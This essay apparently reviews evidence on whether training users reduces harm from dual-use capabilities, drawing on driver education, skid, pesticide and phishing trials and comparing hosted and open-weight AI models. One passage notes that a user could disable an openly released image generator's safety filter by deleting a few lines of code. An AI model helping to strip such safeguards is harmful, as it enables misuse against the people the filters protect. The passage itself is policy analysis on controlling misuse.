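# Does Training Users Reduce Harm from Widely Accessible Dual-Use Capabilities?

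## What licences, training and restrictions each change

A dual-use capability is a tool, substance or skill that has legitimate uses but can also cause serious harm. Cars, guns and pesticides are familiar examples, and capable AI models are a newer one. Export-control law uses the term more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military uses. Governments require courses or tests, check records and ban the most dangerous products, usually combining several of these measures. Training is attractive because it takes nothing away from anyone. Whether it reduces harm is less clear, and may depend on how the harm comes about.

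An accident is harm that the user did not intend, while misuse is harm that the user intended, to other people or to themselves. A driver who misjudges a wet bend has an accident. Someone who deliberately drives into a crowd misuses the car. Driving lessons would not have stopped him, and might have made him more capable of causing harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) likewise defines AI misuse as intentional, which excludes accidents and incompetent use.

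Other fields draw the line between accidents and deliberate harm differently, which affects how their numbers should be read. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a review of 100 workplace studies, counts an injury from another person's wilful act as an accident but excludes deliberate self-injury. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, separates malicious use from malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. Harm from a malfunction is an accident in the sense above, but a trained user can prevent it only by noticing the failure in time.

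### The parts of a licensing regime

A licensing regime is a legal condition on access. *The trend and features of physician workforce supply in China* contrasts it with certification. Anyone may do a certified job without the certificate, but doing a licensed job without the licence is an offence. Licensing can include up to five separate elements: instruction, a test, screening, staged permission and revocation. Screening means checking who applicants are and whether their records give reason to refuse them. Staged permission lets beginners do some things before others, or only under supervision.

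*The evolution of the national licensing system of health care professionals* describes a system that Laos planned for its health professions. Graduates would sit a national competency exam, practise under supervision for three years before getting a full licence, and renew it every five years with evidence of continued training. *A Systematic Review on Professional Regulation and Credentialing of Public Health Workforce* reports that nursing regulators in the United States issue provisional, temporary, conditional and full licences and can suspend them.

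Restriction is a different sort of measure. Here the government withdraws a product, limits its sale or weakens it, whoever the user is.

In practice, licences, training and restrictions are imposed together, which makes it hard to judge what each one changes. A table in *Firearm injury* (Patel, Leach-Kemon and colleagues, 2022) lists the steps for buying a gun in 16 countries. A Canadian buyer takes a safety course, passes a written and a practical test, supplies two references, waits 28 days before processing begins, and passes a background check. A buyer in Japan takes a written exam and a firing test, explains to the police why he needs the gun, and undergoes a review that includes his debts and his relations with his neighbours. An American buyer passes an instant background check. The same table gives firearm deaths per 100,000 people as 0.47 in Canada, 0.02 in Japan and 3.96 in the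 United States.

The table does not show that the courses reduce harm. Brazil also requires a course, along with a shooting test, a psychologist's statement and a clean criminal record, and its figure is 21.93. The British process in the table includes no course, only a certificate, references and a police interview at home, and Britain's figure is 0.04. These countries differ in too many other ways, including how many guns are in circulation and how many of those are illegal, for the comparison to show which requirement makes the difference. Studying the requirements separately can change the conclusion. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* found fewer firearm homicides in American states that require a permit to buy a gun, and no reduction where the law requires only a check at the point of sale.

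### Counting the harm

A short formula keeps the pieces apart:

**Expected harm = N·E·a·s + N·p·u·d**

N is the number of people with access. For accidents, E is each person's yearly use, a is the number of accidents per unit of use, and s is the harm per accident. For misuse, p is the share of people who intend harm, u is their chance of succeeding, and d is the harm they do if they succeed.

Both halves have precedents. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, calculates the expected number of people injured on the roads by multiplying exposure, accidents per unit of exposure and injuries per accident. Exposure is how much a population uses the risky thing, so it equals N·E. This three-way split is still standard, as in Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety* (2025). For misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI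 Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Their number of attackers is N·p, and u combines a year of attempts into one probability.

The parts of a regime act on different letters.

| Measure | Term it aims at | Other terms it may move |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | a | N, E and u, all upwards |
| Test | a, by turning away the least able | N, downwards |
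| Screening | p | N, downwards; a, where the record bears on carelessness |
| Staged permission | a and E among beginners | s, if the early stages are the milder ones |
| Revocation | p and a, once somebody notices a problem | N, slightly downwards |
| Restriction | N | use of substitutes, upwards |
| Safer product | s and d | E, if users feel safer |

Instruction has the most side effects. A course can give people the confidence or the certificate they need to start, which raises N, and it can lead them to do more of the activity, which raises E. It also teaches whoever attends. A safer product works without the user's cooperation. *A life course approach to injury prevention* reproduces the injury researcher William Haddon's matrix for car crashes. Driver skill and airbags are in different cells of the matrix because skill works before the crash and an airbag works during it.

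Training can fail to reduce accidents if it also leads people to drive more. Suppose 100,000 drivers each cover 10,000 kilometres a year and have one accident per million kilometres, which makes 1,000 accidents in total. A course that cuts the accident rate by 10% brings this down to 900 if they drive the same distance. If the course also leads them to drive 11.1% further, they have about 1,000 accidents again. In general, a cut of r in the accident rate is cancelled when the distance driven grows by r/(1 − r), so a 20% cut still reduces accidents if the distance grows by less than 25%.

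Economists who study liability law similarly distinguish how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Nilsson says researchers seldom study how safety measures affect exposure. The driver education trials are the obvious place to look for such effects.

The formula and its break-even point cover harm but not benefits. Those drivers travelled 11% more with the same number of accidents, and they may think that worthwhile. A measure that reduces harm only by lowering N or E also gives up some of the benefits of use. Anderljung and Hazell make the corresponding point about limits on AI, which can reduce legitimate use more than they reduce misuse.

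Misuse follows a different pattern in the same population of 100,000 drivers. Suppose one driver in 10,000, or ten people, intends harm and each has a 20% chance of succeeding, so that there are two successful attacks a year. Screening that catches half of the ten prevents one attack but makes no visible difference to the 1,000 accidents, since it removes only five drivers. The course prevents 100 accidents but no attacks, and if it raises the attackers' chance of success from 20% to 22%, it adds 0.2 attacks a year.

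The effect of extra exposure also depends on whether it comes through E or N. If existing drivers drive 11% more, the number of attackers doesn't change, but if 11% more people take up driving and the newcomers are as likely as anyone else to mean harm, attacks also rise by 11%. This matters little for cars. But when one person can hurt thousands, d is so large that the misuse half can outweigh the accident half even when p is tiny. A course that widens access could then do net harm even if it made every graduate more careful.

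AI can help attackers in more than one way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion to the paper by Murray and colleagues, models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates that AI adds risk in seven of them. None of the four factors in the model dominates; AI raises both the number and the quality of attacks. The paper calls its figures tentative and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, so the overall pattern is more useful than the estimates.

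Restricting a product or method can lead people to switch to another, which is called substitution. The restriction can still reduce harm, but only if the substitute is less dangerous. If 100 people a year attempt harm with a method that succeeds 40% of the time, and a ban pushes all of them to a method that succeeds 10% of the time, successes fall from 40 to 10 even though the number of attempts is unchanged. This is the reasoning behind bans on the most toxic pesticides. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

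### Measuring the effect

The cleanest way to measure the effect of training is a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random who gets the course. The two groups then differ only by chance and by the course itself. But training often goes to a whole village, school or firm, and people in one place talk to each other, so researchers may randomise whole groups instead, in what is called a cluster trial. People in the same group resemble each other, so a cluster trial of a thousand people provides less information than a trial that randomises a thousand people individually.

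*Including variants on randomized trials* (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of the medical-evidence network Cochrane, gives the example of a trial that randomized 21 classrooms containing 625 children. Even a slight correlation between the outcomes of children in the same classroom (0.02) reduces the effective size of the treatment group from 295 to 187. Ignoring this correlation gives an odds ratio of 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.15. Correcting for it widens the interval to roughly 0.50 to 1.27. Reviewers have found many cluster trials that skipped this correction.

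Legislatures don't assign gun laws at random, so researchers compare the same place before and after a law, which mixes the law's effect with those of anything else that changed in those years. Adding a comparison place helps if the two were on similar paths. A synthetic control builds the comparison from a weighted mix of states or countries without the law that closely tracks the place of interest in the years before it. The gap between them afterwards is the estimated effect. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, explain that the method requires a good match over a long earlier period and no other gun law arriving in the meantime. Researchers usually check the result by running the same procedure on places that never passed the law and seeing how often a gap of that size appears.

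The choice of method can change a study's result. Degli Esposti and colleagues review a study of eight American states that loosened their rules on carrying guns. Its synthetic control analysis showed a rise in homicide only in New Mexico, while a conventional comparison of changes over time showed a significant rise overall. They also cite simulations in which the models common in gun research often produced false positives. Agreement between methods therefore deserves more trust than any single estimate. Of the 17 studies in their review, 16 concern one country.

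Most of these studies report a relative risk (RR), the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in the other. An RR of 1 means no difference, and 0.9 means a rate 10% lower. The 95% interval around the RR gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. An RR of 0.90 with an interval from 0.60 to 1.35 is compatible with a large benefit and with a large harm, so the study has settled very little. An RR of 0.99 with an interval from 0.96 to 1.02 rules out any large effect, although both intervals include 1. Cochrane's *Interpreting statistical significance* calls it a common mistake to read a wide interval that includes 1 as proof of no effect. As a rough guide, *GRADE guidelines 6. Rating the quality of evidence* treats an RR under 0.75 or over 1.25 as an appreciable benefit or harm, and an interval that includes such values can be a reason to trust the evidence less.

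The denominator matters as much as the interval. Accidents per kilometre measure only a. Accidents per licence-holder measure E·a, so they also reflect any extra driving. Only accidents per person originally offered the course, licensed or not, also include the effect of the course bringing more people onto the road. A course can therefore reduce accidents per kilometre without reducing accidents per person offered it.

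Accidents are also rare, and Nilsson models them with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A group that averages 100 accidents a year can therefore have anywhere from about 80 to 120 in a given year by chance alone. This makes a real 10% reduction hard to detect, which is one reason researchers so often measure test scores instead.

Scores are a weak proxy for harm. They show what people can do while observed, but they don't measure E or intent, so a person who plans harm can still score highly. Murray and colleagues similarly object to AI safety frameworks because benchmark scores measure a model's capability, which is only a source of risk. Dyreborg and colleagues found that training and coaching did less to prevent injuries than changes to machines and workplaces, especially changes that work without any decision by the worker. They add that training still has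 a role but is ineffective without other efforts. Their literature search ended in 2015, and only about a third of the studies were of high quality.

### Hosted and open-weight AI models

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can refuse requests, log use and cut off users. An open-weight model has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and modify.

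Whether a provider hosts a model or releases its weights affects which licensing restrictions can be enforced. Anderljung and Hazell list customer checks, filters on what a model will do, and loss of access for people who break the terms, all of which they note may depend on the provider keeping the weights. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, a user could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so screening on a hosted model may hold back a given capability for less than a year.

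## Driver education and the extra driving it brings

American high schools began offering driving courses in the 1930s, and by the early 1960s some 30 studies, taken together, linked the courses to fewer crashes and traffic violations. Williams, Preusser and Ledingham (2009) explain in *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* that researchers stopped believing these studies because many of them compared students who had chosen to take a course with students who had not, and people who volunteer tend to be safer drivers anyway. An insurer could therefore sensibly give graduates a discount, as Allstate did from 1952, even if the course had taught them nothing. To measure the effect of the course itself, researchers had to assign students to it at random.

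### Three trials of school courses

*School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001), a Cochrane review, found three randomised trials that compared a school driving course with no course. The trials date from 1982 to 1984 and covered 17,965 young people. The reviewers searched again in 2006 and found no more. They counted licences and crashes but left out driving skill because they were not certain that better skill leads to fewer crashes.

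By far the largest trial took place in DeKalb County, Georgia. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent more than $4 million on it. One group of students took a 72-hour course built around the driving behaviours that safety experts rated most important, from a list of over 1,700. It included classroom lessons, simulators, a closed track and road driving, some of it at night. The usual American course at the time had 30 hours in the classroom and six at the wheel. A second group took a basic 24-hour course that covered what they needed to pass the licence test and included one hour on the road. A third group took neither course, though their parents or a private driving school could still teach them. A computer assigned 16,338 students to the three groups, which matched on sex, school grades and parents' social status.

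The Australian trial recruited 779 young men in Melbourne who already held learner permits. Three of its groups took courses of 7 to 22 hours, and the fourth arranged its own practice. The New Zealand trial recruited 848 secondary school students from 23 schools in Christchurch. The trained students drove for eight hours, watched another student drive for eight hours, and attended ten lectures.

| Trial | Trained students who crashed | Controls who crashed | RR (95% interval) |
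|---|---|---|---|
| DeKalb County | 3,000 of 10,894 (27.5%) | 1,456 of 5,444 (26.7%) | 1.03 (0.98 to 1.09) |
| Melbourne | 230 of 549 (42%) | 80 of 193 (42%) | 1.01 (0.83 to 1.23) |
| Christchurch | 90 of 561 (16%) | 33 of 227 (14.5%) | 1.10 (0.76 to 1.59) |

No trial showed that its course reduced crashes. Combining the trials gives an RR of 1.03, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.08, but DeKalb supplies 92% of the weight, so the combined result is nearly the same as DeKalb's. The other two trials are too small to exclude a useful benefit or a serious harm. The Melbourne researchers also randomised in clusters, and the interval in the table is calculated from the raw counts without correcting for this, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. The trained men in Melbourne scored higher on tests of traffic law and safety but crashed as often as the others.

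Nearly everyone in the control groups who wanted a licence still learned to drive, from a parent or a paid instructor, and had to pass the state's test. The trials therefore measure what a school course adds to ordinary learning, not what would happen if people drove with no instruction at all.

### Earlier licences

The clearest effect of the courses was that students got their licences sooner. In Christchurch, trained boys got theirs 111 days after joining the trial, compared with 300 days for untrained boys, and trained girls took 105 days, compared with 415. The DeKalb trial found a much smaller gap, with 87.3% of trained students licensed soon after the course and 84.3% of controls. Williams and colleagues point out that the DeKalb researchers had admitted only students who said they wanted a licence as soon as possible. These students would have got licences quickly without a course,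 so the trial probably understates how much a course speeds up licensing among teenagers in general.

Even that small gap in licensing is enough to account for the extra crashes. Crashes per licence were 3,000/9,510, or 31.5%, for the trained students and 1,456/4,588, or 31.7%, for the controls. The trained group had 3.6% more licensed drivers per student and 0.6% fewer crashes per licensed driver, which together make the 3% excess in crashes per student. If the trained group had got licences at the control group's rate, it would have had about 330 fewer licensed drivers. At the control group's crash rate, roughly 100 of those 330 would have crashed, compared with the trained group's actual excess of about 86. The course needed to cut crashes per licensed driver by about 3.5% to cancel out its own effect on licensing.

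This second comparison is not randomised. The offer of a course was random, but the students decided when to get a licence, so the licensed students in the two groups may have differed. There is some evidence that they did, since licensed controls reported driving more than licensed graduates did. The two counts also cover different periods. The licence count stops about six months after a student's sixteenth birthday or the end of the course, whichever came later, while the crash count runs for two to four years, so some of the students who crashed must have got their licences after the licence count ended. The near-equality fits the idea that extra licensing caused the extra crashes, but it doesn't prove that the course left driving skill unchanged.

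The same weakness affects the best-known result in favour of training, that licensed graduates in DeKalb crashed less often than licensed controls in the first six months. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) cites a reanalysis that puts the reduction at 13.1%, and notes that these are the most dangerous months of a driver's life. Williams and colleagues do not accept this comparison as a test of the course, because the licensed students were self-selected and the graduates among them were driving less. They add that the basic 24-hour course did as well as the 72-hour one. If the instruction were preventing crashes, the longer course should have prevented more.

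The early advantage disappeared when researchers counted everyone assigned to a group, whether or not they got a licence. The most sophisticated reanalyses of this kind, by Lund and colleagues (1986) and Davis (1990), found more crashes among the students assigned to the long course. *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education* (Peck, 1996), a review of the DeKalb evidence for California's motor vehicle department, likewise concluded that the training brought no safety benefit and raised teenage accidents through earlier licensing.

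The Christchurch figures are harder to explain. The trial followed students for up to 18 months, during which trained boys held a licence for about 440 days on average and untrained boys for about 250. For girls, the averages were about 440 and 130. If crashes rose in proportion to time with a licence, trained girls should have had around three times as many as untrained girls. But trained students as a whole had only 10% more crashes. The course may have made each day of driving safer, or teenagers who got a licence early may not have driven much. Only 123 students crashed in the whole trial, so chance could also explain much of the result.

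### When a course keeps people off the road

A driving course can also slow licensing, depending on what it replaces. In Connecticut, free lessons at school had been the easy way to get a licence. After some high schools dropped their courses, Williams and colleagues report, licensing among 16- and 17-year-olds fell by 73% and crashes fell substantially. In 1993, Louisiana required 26 hours of instruction, at a cost of several hundred dollars, from anyone who wanted to drive at 15, but only six hours from those who waited until 16. Licensing among 15-year-olds fell by about a third, and crashes per 15-year-old fell by between 11% and 20%, but crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose. If Louisiana's course prevented deaths or injuries, it did so because its cost and length discouraged 15-year-olds from getting licences.

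Motorcycle training may also affect how much people ride. Cochrane's *Motorcycle rider training for preventing road traffic crashes* covers 23 studies, only three of them randomised trials. Most have serious flaws, such as small samples or poor control for differences between trained and untrained riders, and the reviewers could not say whether training makes riders safer. The one pattern they identified was that compulsory training before the licence may discourage people from finishing the process, which may reduce crashes by reducing the number of riders.

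Denmark is the main exception. In 1986 it introduced compulsory lessons with defensive driving, closed-course practice and increasingly difficult road and night driving. Crashes fell by 35% among the drivers it affected and by 17% among drivers aged 25 to 54, whom it did not affect. That is a substantial relative fall of about 22%, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the lessons from other changes that affected young drivers in those years.

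Whether extra licensing should count against a course is partly a matter of values. Some defenders of driver education say that society has already agreed to let teenagers drive at a certain age, and that driving always brings some crashes. Williams and colleagues, drawing on the road safety researchers Mayhew and Simpson, reply that legislators require driver education because they expect it to make driving safer, not to help young people get around. If it only brings more driving, legislators should decide openly whether the added mobility is worth the added injuries.

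Roberts and Kwan wrote while the British government was expanding a programme of 50-minute school talks, largely about how to pass the driving test. They calculated that if the talks raised the share of teenagers with licences by 2%, another 27 teenagers a year might be killed or seriously injured. They recommended that nobody offer driver education outside a randomised trial.

### Training people who already drive

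Courses for licensed drivers mostly avoid this problem, because the people who take them already drive. If training works and earlier licensing only hides the benefit, the benefit should be visible among these drivers.

Training licensed drivers appears to prevent few crashes, if any. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 24 randomised trials, all but one of them American, with more than 300,000 participants. AstraZeneca, a drug company with 26,000 sales representatives on the road, commissioned the review to find out whether the driver courses it was already paying for worked. The 15 trials that reported crashes gave a pooled relative risk of 0.98, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.01, so training reduced crashes by about 4% at best. The true effect may be smaller still, because the trials showed signs of publication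 bias, meaning that disappointing results were less likely to be published.

The four trials that reported crashes with injuries had a combined RR of 1.12, but the interval runs from 0.88 to 1.41 and their results were inconsistent, so they don't establish whether training affects the risk of injury crashes. Traffic offences fell slightly (RR 0.96, interval 0.94 to 0.98), though Ker and colleagues think bias in the trials may explain the drop.

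These trials have two limitations. Twenty of the 24 tested remedial courses for drivers with bad records, who may be harder to teach than most people, and the "education" was sometimes only a letter of advice or a manual sent by post. But the reviewers found no substantial difference between postal, group and one-to-one teaching, and no significant difference between remedial and advanced courses.

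### Confidence and skill

Teaching people to handle an emergency can make them more willing to risk one. Researchers in Stockholm gave 53 learner drivers half an hour each on a simulated slippery surface. They trained one randomly chosen group to brake and swerve as skilfully as possible, and showed the other group how limited and unpredictable their control would be. A week later, the first group rated their own skill higher than the second did, but the two groups drove equally well.

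Larger studies also found that training could make drivers more confident without making them safer. After Finland added skid training to its driving curriculum in 1990, new drivers were more confident on slippery roads and less afraid of them, but their accidents on those roads did not fall. Williams and colleagues cite several studies in which young people who took advanced courses, particularly young men, crashed more than comparable drivers who had not. They also mention an American finding that racing drivers have worse records on ordinary roads than other motorists of the same age, sex and mileage.

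An investigation in Norway concluded that slippery-road courses significantly raised accident rates. Economists there suggested one explanation: learners start out overestimating the danger of ice, and the course reduces their fear more than it reduces the danger. If so, crashes can rise even when the number of drivers and the distance they cover stay the same, because each kilometre becomes riskier.

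The effect isn't universal. Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) studied 169 students on a Norwegian anti-skid course adapted to different types of young driver and found no significant change in accident risk or confidence. The sample is much too small to detect a change in accidents, though the result on confidence is more informative. What the course teaches seems to matter. According to *What is the effect of skid courses?*, a summary by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, short courses on getting out of a skid do not work and may do harm if drivers come to rely on the skill. Courses on avoiding skids don't appear to do harm, although their graduates seem less inclined to stay off slippery roads.

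### The case for newer courses

Defenders of training can fairly object that the school trials are old. The DeKalb students learned before mobile phones, modern car safety and graduated licensing, which makes beginners drive under restrictions before they get a full licence. IIHS, the American insurers' highway safety institute, reports Peck's 2011 argument that graduated licensing has delayed licences for all teenagers in many places, so trained and untrained students should now start driving at closer to the same time. That should reduce the extra driving that undermined the older courses. Some states undo part of this by letting students who complete a course skip supervised practice or drive at night sooner. Walshe and colleagues also cite recent evidence from Ohio, where drivers who had to take lessons crashed less at first than those who waited until 18 and could skip them, though nobody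 randomised these drivers or measured how much they drove.

The better argument is about what the courses teach. Older courses spent most of their time on car handling, while newer ones train hazard perception, which means spotting dangers early, such as a parked van that may hide a child or a junction where someone may pull out. An older review by TRL, Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, concluded that driver training has little or no direct effect on new drivers' collisions, with hazard perception training as the exception. The skill can be taught. NHTSA describes a review of 19 studies in which young drivers improved after hazard training every time, but none of the studies measured crashes.

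*Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016) examined whether a short computer course in spotting hazards reduced crashes among 5,251 Californians aged 16 to 18. They had all just passed the road test, so the training could not affect when they got a licence. In alternate weeks, six licensing offices gave new drivers either a hazard test followed by the course or the test alone. Trained drivers identified about two of nine hazards before the course and nearly seven after it. Over the next 12 months, there was no overall difference in crashes between the trained and untrained groups. Trained men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained men, and trained women had 10.7% more than untrained women, but only the men's result was statistically significant.

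There is no obvious reason why the course should help only men, since hazards look the same to both sexes. A benefit that appears in one subgroup but not in the whole sample often fails to appear again in the next study. Drivers' scores on the hazard test, and how much they improved, were also unrelated to whether they crashed, so it is doubtful that the men crashed less because of what the test measures.

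Britain has since run a larger trial of newer methods. The Department for Transport (2025) recruited over 28,000 learners and new drivers aged 17 to 24 and published the results in November 2025. Helman and Weekley (2024) report in *Driver2020* that researchers randomly offered learners a practice logbook, online hazard training or a day-long safety course, and offered people who had just passed the test either a driving-monitor app or a mentoring agreement with a parent or other adult. None of the five measures reduced collisions in the first year. Learners offered hazard training had 0.041 collisions per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.045 in their control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

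Only 3% to 16% of the people offered each measure used it at all. If 16% of a group took a course and it cut their collisions by a fifth, the whole group's rate would fall by about 3%, too little for a trial of this size to detect. Driver2020 is therefore better evidence about offering voluntary training than about the training itself. In the trial's report on learners, Weekley, Helman and colleagues (2024) found that those who took the hazard training reported less speeding and needed fewer attempts to pass the theory test. Volunteers who finish an online course may be more careful people, as in the studies of the 1950s, though the researchers matched them with similar controls to reduce this problem. The pandemic also stopped driving tests for long periods and left the learner groups at less than half their planned size.

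Driver2020 may also help explain the Christchurch puzzle. Among learners who passed after the pandemic began, doubling a young man's yearly distance from 2,500 to 5,000 miles raised his chance of a collision from 18.8% to 23.1%, an increase of less than a quarter. If crashes rise that slowly with distance, a calculation that assumes a fixed accident rate per mile overstates the harm from extra driving by people who already hold a licence. Someone who gets a licence a year earlier is a different case, because he goes from no solo driving to some at the age when he is most likely to crash.

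The DRIVER trial, which should tell us most about modern lessons, is still running. According to the protocol Walshe and colleagues published in December 2025, it will randomly assign 999 learners aged 16 and 17 to three equal groups in Pennsylvania, which does not require professional lessons. One group gets six hours with a driving instructor. Another gets about two hours of online training in spotting hazards and paying attention to the road. The third gets an online course of the same length about car maintenance, seat belts and child seats, which teaches no driving skills. The researchers expect the online hazard training to improve safety more than the instructor's lessons, because it concentrates on the mistakes that cause most beginners' crashes.

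The trial has no results yet. Center for Injury Research and Prevention's *Charting the Road Ahead* (2025), a note from the group that runs it, gave 2027 as the expected end of enrolment. The registry record, as reproduced in Tundra Space's *Driver Education Research Study*, still listed the trial as recruiting in April 2026, with a completion date of December 2027.

Even a clear result from DRIVER will not show whether free lessons lead teenagers to drive more. Williams and colleagues calculated that detecting a 10% cut in first-year crashes, from 20% of drivers to 18%, would take about 6,200 students in each group. DRIVER has 333 in each, so its main measure of crash risk is the number of times a driver brakes hard per 100 miles, which a phone app records in the first two months after licensing. Earlier studies link hard braking to crashes, and dividing by distance corrects a gap in the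 DeKalb data, which had no good record of how far anyone drove. But a rate per mile does not reflect any extra miles driven, and the trial admits only learners who already plan to get a licence and will have a car. It therefore leaves out other teenagers who might start driving sooner if lessons were free, as apparently happened in Connecticut.

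## Safety training for pesticide users and office workers

Farmers who spray crops and office workers who read email already face the risk every day, so a safety course is unlikely to expose many more people to it. School driving courses did lead more people to drive, which made it hard to tell whether the teaching itself worked. That question is simpler for farmers and office workers, but training still reduces harm only if people attend the course, learn something from it and change what they do in ways that matter enough. Many evaluations test learning with a quiz but don't measure changes in behavior or harm.

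### Pesticide training in Uganda

Ssekkadde, Tomberge and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Intervention Effects on Pesticide-Related Knowledge, Attitudes, Practices, Exposure, and Health*, followed 539 Ugandan smallholders through nearly all of these steps. They randomly assigned 12 subcounties to three groups of four. Farmers in one group got a two-day course, those in another got the course and 20 text messages, and the rest got neither. The course took about 45 people at a time and covered health, the environment, spraying equipment and an introduction to integrated pest management, which relies less on chemicals. The texts were sent over eight months and were meant only to get farmers to buy and wear protective gear. About 92% of the farmers offered the course completed both days.

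The researchers interviewed the farmers before the course and again 12 months later. The table shows how much each trained group's scores differed from the control group's at the end. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Course only (95% interval) | Course and texts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +4.4 (0.2 to 8.6) | +6.1 (1.9 to 10.3) |
| Attitudes | no significant change | +6.6 (0.6 to 12.5) |
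| General practices | no significant change | no significant change |
| Exposure during spraying | −1.21 (−2.15 to −0.10) | −1.64 (−2.52 to −0.61) |
| Symptoms of poisoning | no significant change | −1.1 (−1.7 to −0.3) |

The course alone raised knowledge scores by about two-thirds of a question on a 15-question test. General practices, such as following the label or disposing of empty containers safely, did not change significantly in either group. The researchers had matched each knowledge question to a practice question, and before the course the farmers averaged 74 on knowledge and 60 on practice. They already knew more about safety than they put into practice, which limited what further information could achieve.

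Exposure during spraying fell in both groups by 3% to 5% of its starting level. Farmers reported wearing more protective gear, but the general practice score could stay the same because it didn't include gear. Glove use rose by 16% with the texts. Ssekkadde and colleagues suspect that the course covered more than farmers could absorb and apply, whereas the texts repeated a single request.

Only the farmers who got texts reported fewer symptoms of poisoning, and the drop was 1.1 points, or about a third of one symptom. Farmers had started with an average of five of the 31 symptoms on the researchers' list. Even this small drop may overstate the benefit, because all the results come from interviews, and farmers who had received 20 messages about protective gear knew which answers the interviewers hoped for. The researchers recommend that future trials also test farmers' blood for cholinesterase,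 an enzyme that some insecticides block.

Training had looked much more effective in an earlier Ugandan survey, where trained farmers had exposure scores about 15% lower than untrained farmers. Ssekkadde and colleagues used that gap to decide how many people to recruit for their own trial, but the reduction they found was only a quarter to a third as large. The two sets of scores may not be perfectly comparable, but careful farmers are probably more likely to take courses, just as careful teenagers were more likely to choose driving lessons.

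Older pesticide studies also found that knowledge improved more reliably than behaviour. A systematic review published in 2021 covered 31 studies, 21 of which tested education alone. Of the 18 education studies that measured knowledge, 17 found an improvement. Four randomised trials of education measured behaviour, and only the smallest, with 70 Thai farmers, found a clear change. However, two of the other three had no untrained group because they taught both groups about pesticides. Among all the education studies, behaviour improved in about eight of nine that taught farmers and their families, but in only one of five that taught hired farmworkers. The most likely explanation is that hired workers often can't choose the chemical, the equipment or the hours. Two-thirds of the education studies were low quality, and only four of the 21 used objective measures such as urine tests.

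All of this concerns accidental poisoning. To reduce deliberate self-poisoning, researchers have tried locked storage boxes and governments have banned the most toxic products.

### Fake phishing emails

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers test their staff with fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. This trains potential victims rather than potential attackers, so it aims to reduce expected harm by lowering u, the attacker's chance of success.

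UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees in 2023, and *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyses the results. The medical centre randomly assigned staff to five groups of nearly 4,000 and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw, depending on their group, a page of general tips, an interactive exercise with questions, or a version of one of these adapted to the email that had fooled them.

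Training reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The odds of failing were 9.5% lower in the trained groups, with an interval from 5% to 14%. The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to the click rate for the vacation email, which was 31.0% in the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in each trained group.

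A reduction of 1.7 percentage points does little to stop an attacker who can write to many people at once. If an attacker emails 20 employees who each independently have a 10% chance of clicking, there is an 88% chance that at least one will click. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 82%. A click does not always lead to a break-in, since the victim may still have to enter a password or open a file, and the trial didn't measure those later steps.

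In San Diego, the training had little chance to work because so few people took it. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. In a typical month about 10% of staff clicked on the fake email, so only about 2.4% finished a lesson. Employees completed 23% of first-time sessions and 24% of repeat ones, so fatigue alone doesn't explain the low completion rate. Training only the people who clicked also missed many who would click later. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had fallen for at least one fake email, including hundreds who had avoided the previous seven.

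### Did the finished lessons help?

Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who saw one but did not finish it. The medical centre randomly assigned people to the interactive lesson but not to finishing it. Employees could close the lesson, so those who answered every question may already have been more careful with email than those who closed it.

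Ho and colleagues give a reason to think the interactive lesson itself helped. If its finishers did better only because they were conscientious, people who finished the static pages of tips should also have done better, and they did not. But finishing a static page took much less effort than answering every question in an interactive exercise. Employees completed 33% and 24% of the two kinds of static session, compared with 16% and 24% of the interactive ones. The people who finished the interactive lessons may therefore have been more diligent to begin with, and Ho and colleagues accept that selection could explain the whole result.

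*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern at another American university, across 17 fake phishing campaigns that reached 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Employees who engaged with the training page went on to click more persistently than those who dismissed it. People were also more likely to click again if the next email used similar tricks, which we would not expect if the training had taught them to recognize those tricks.

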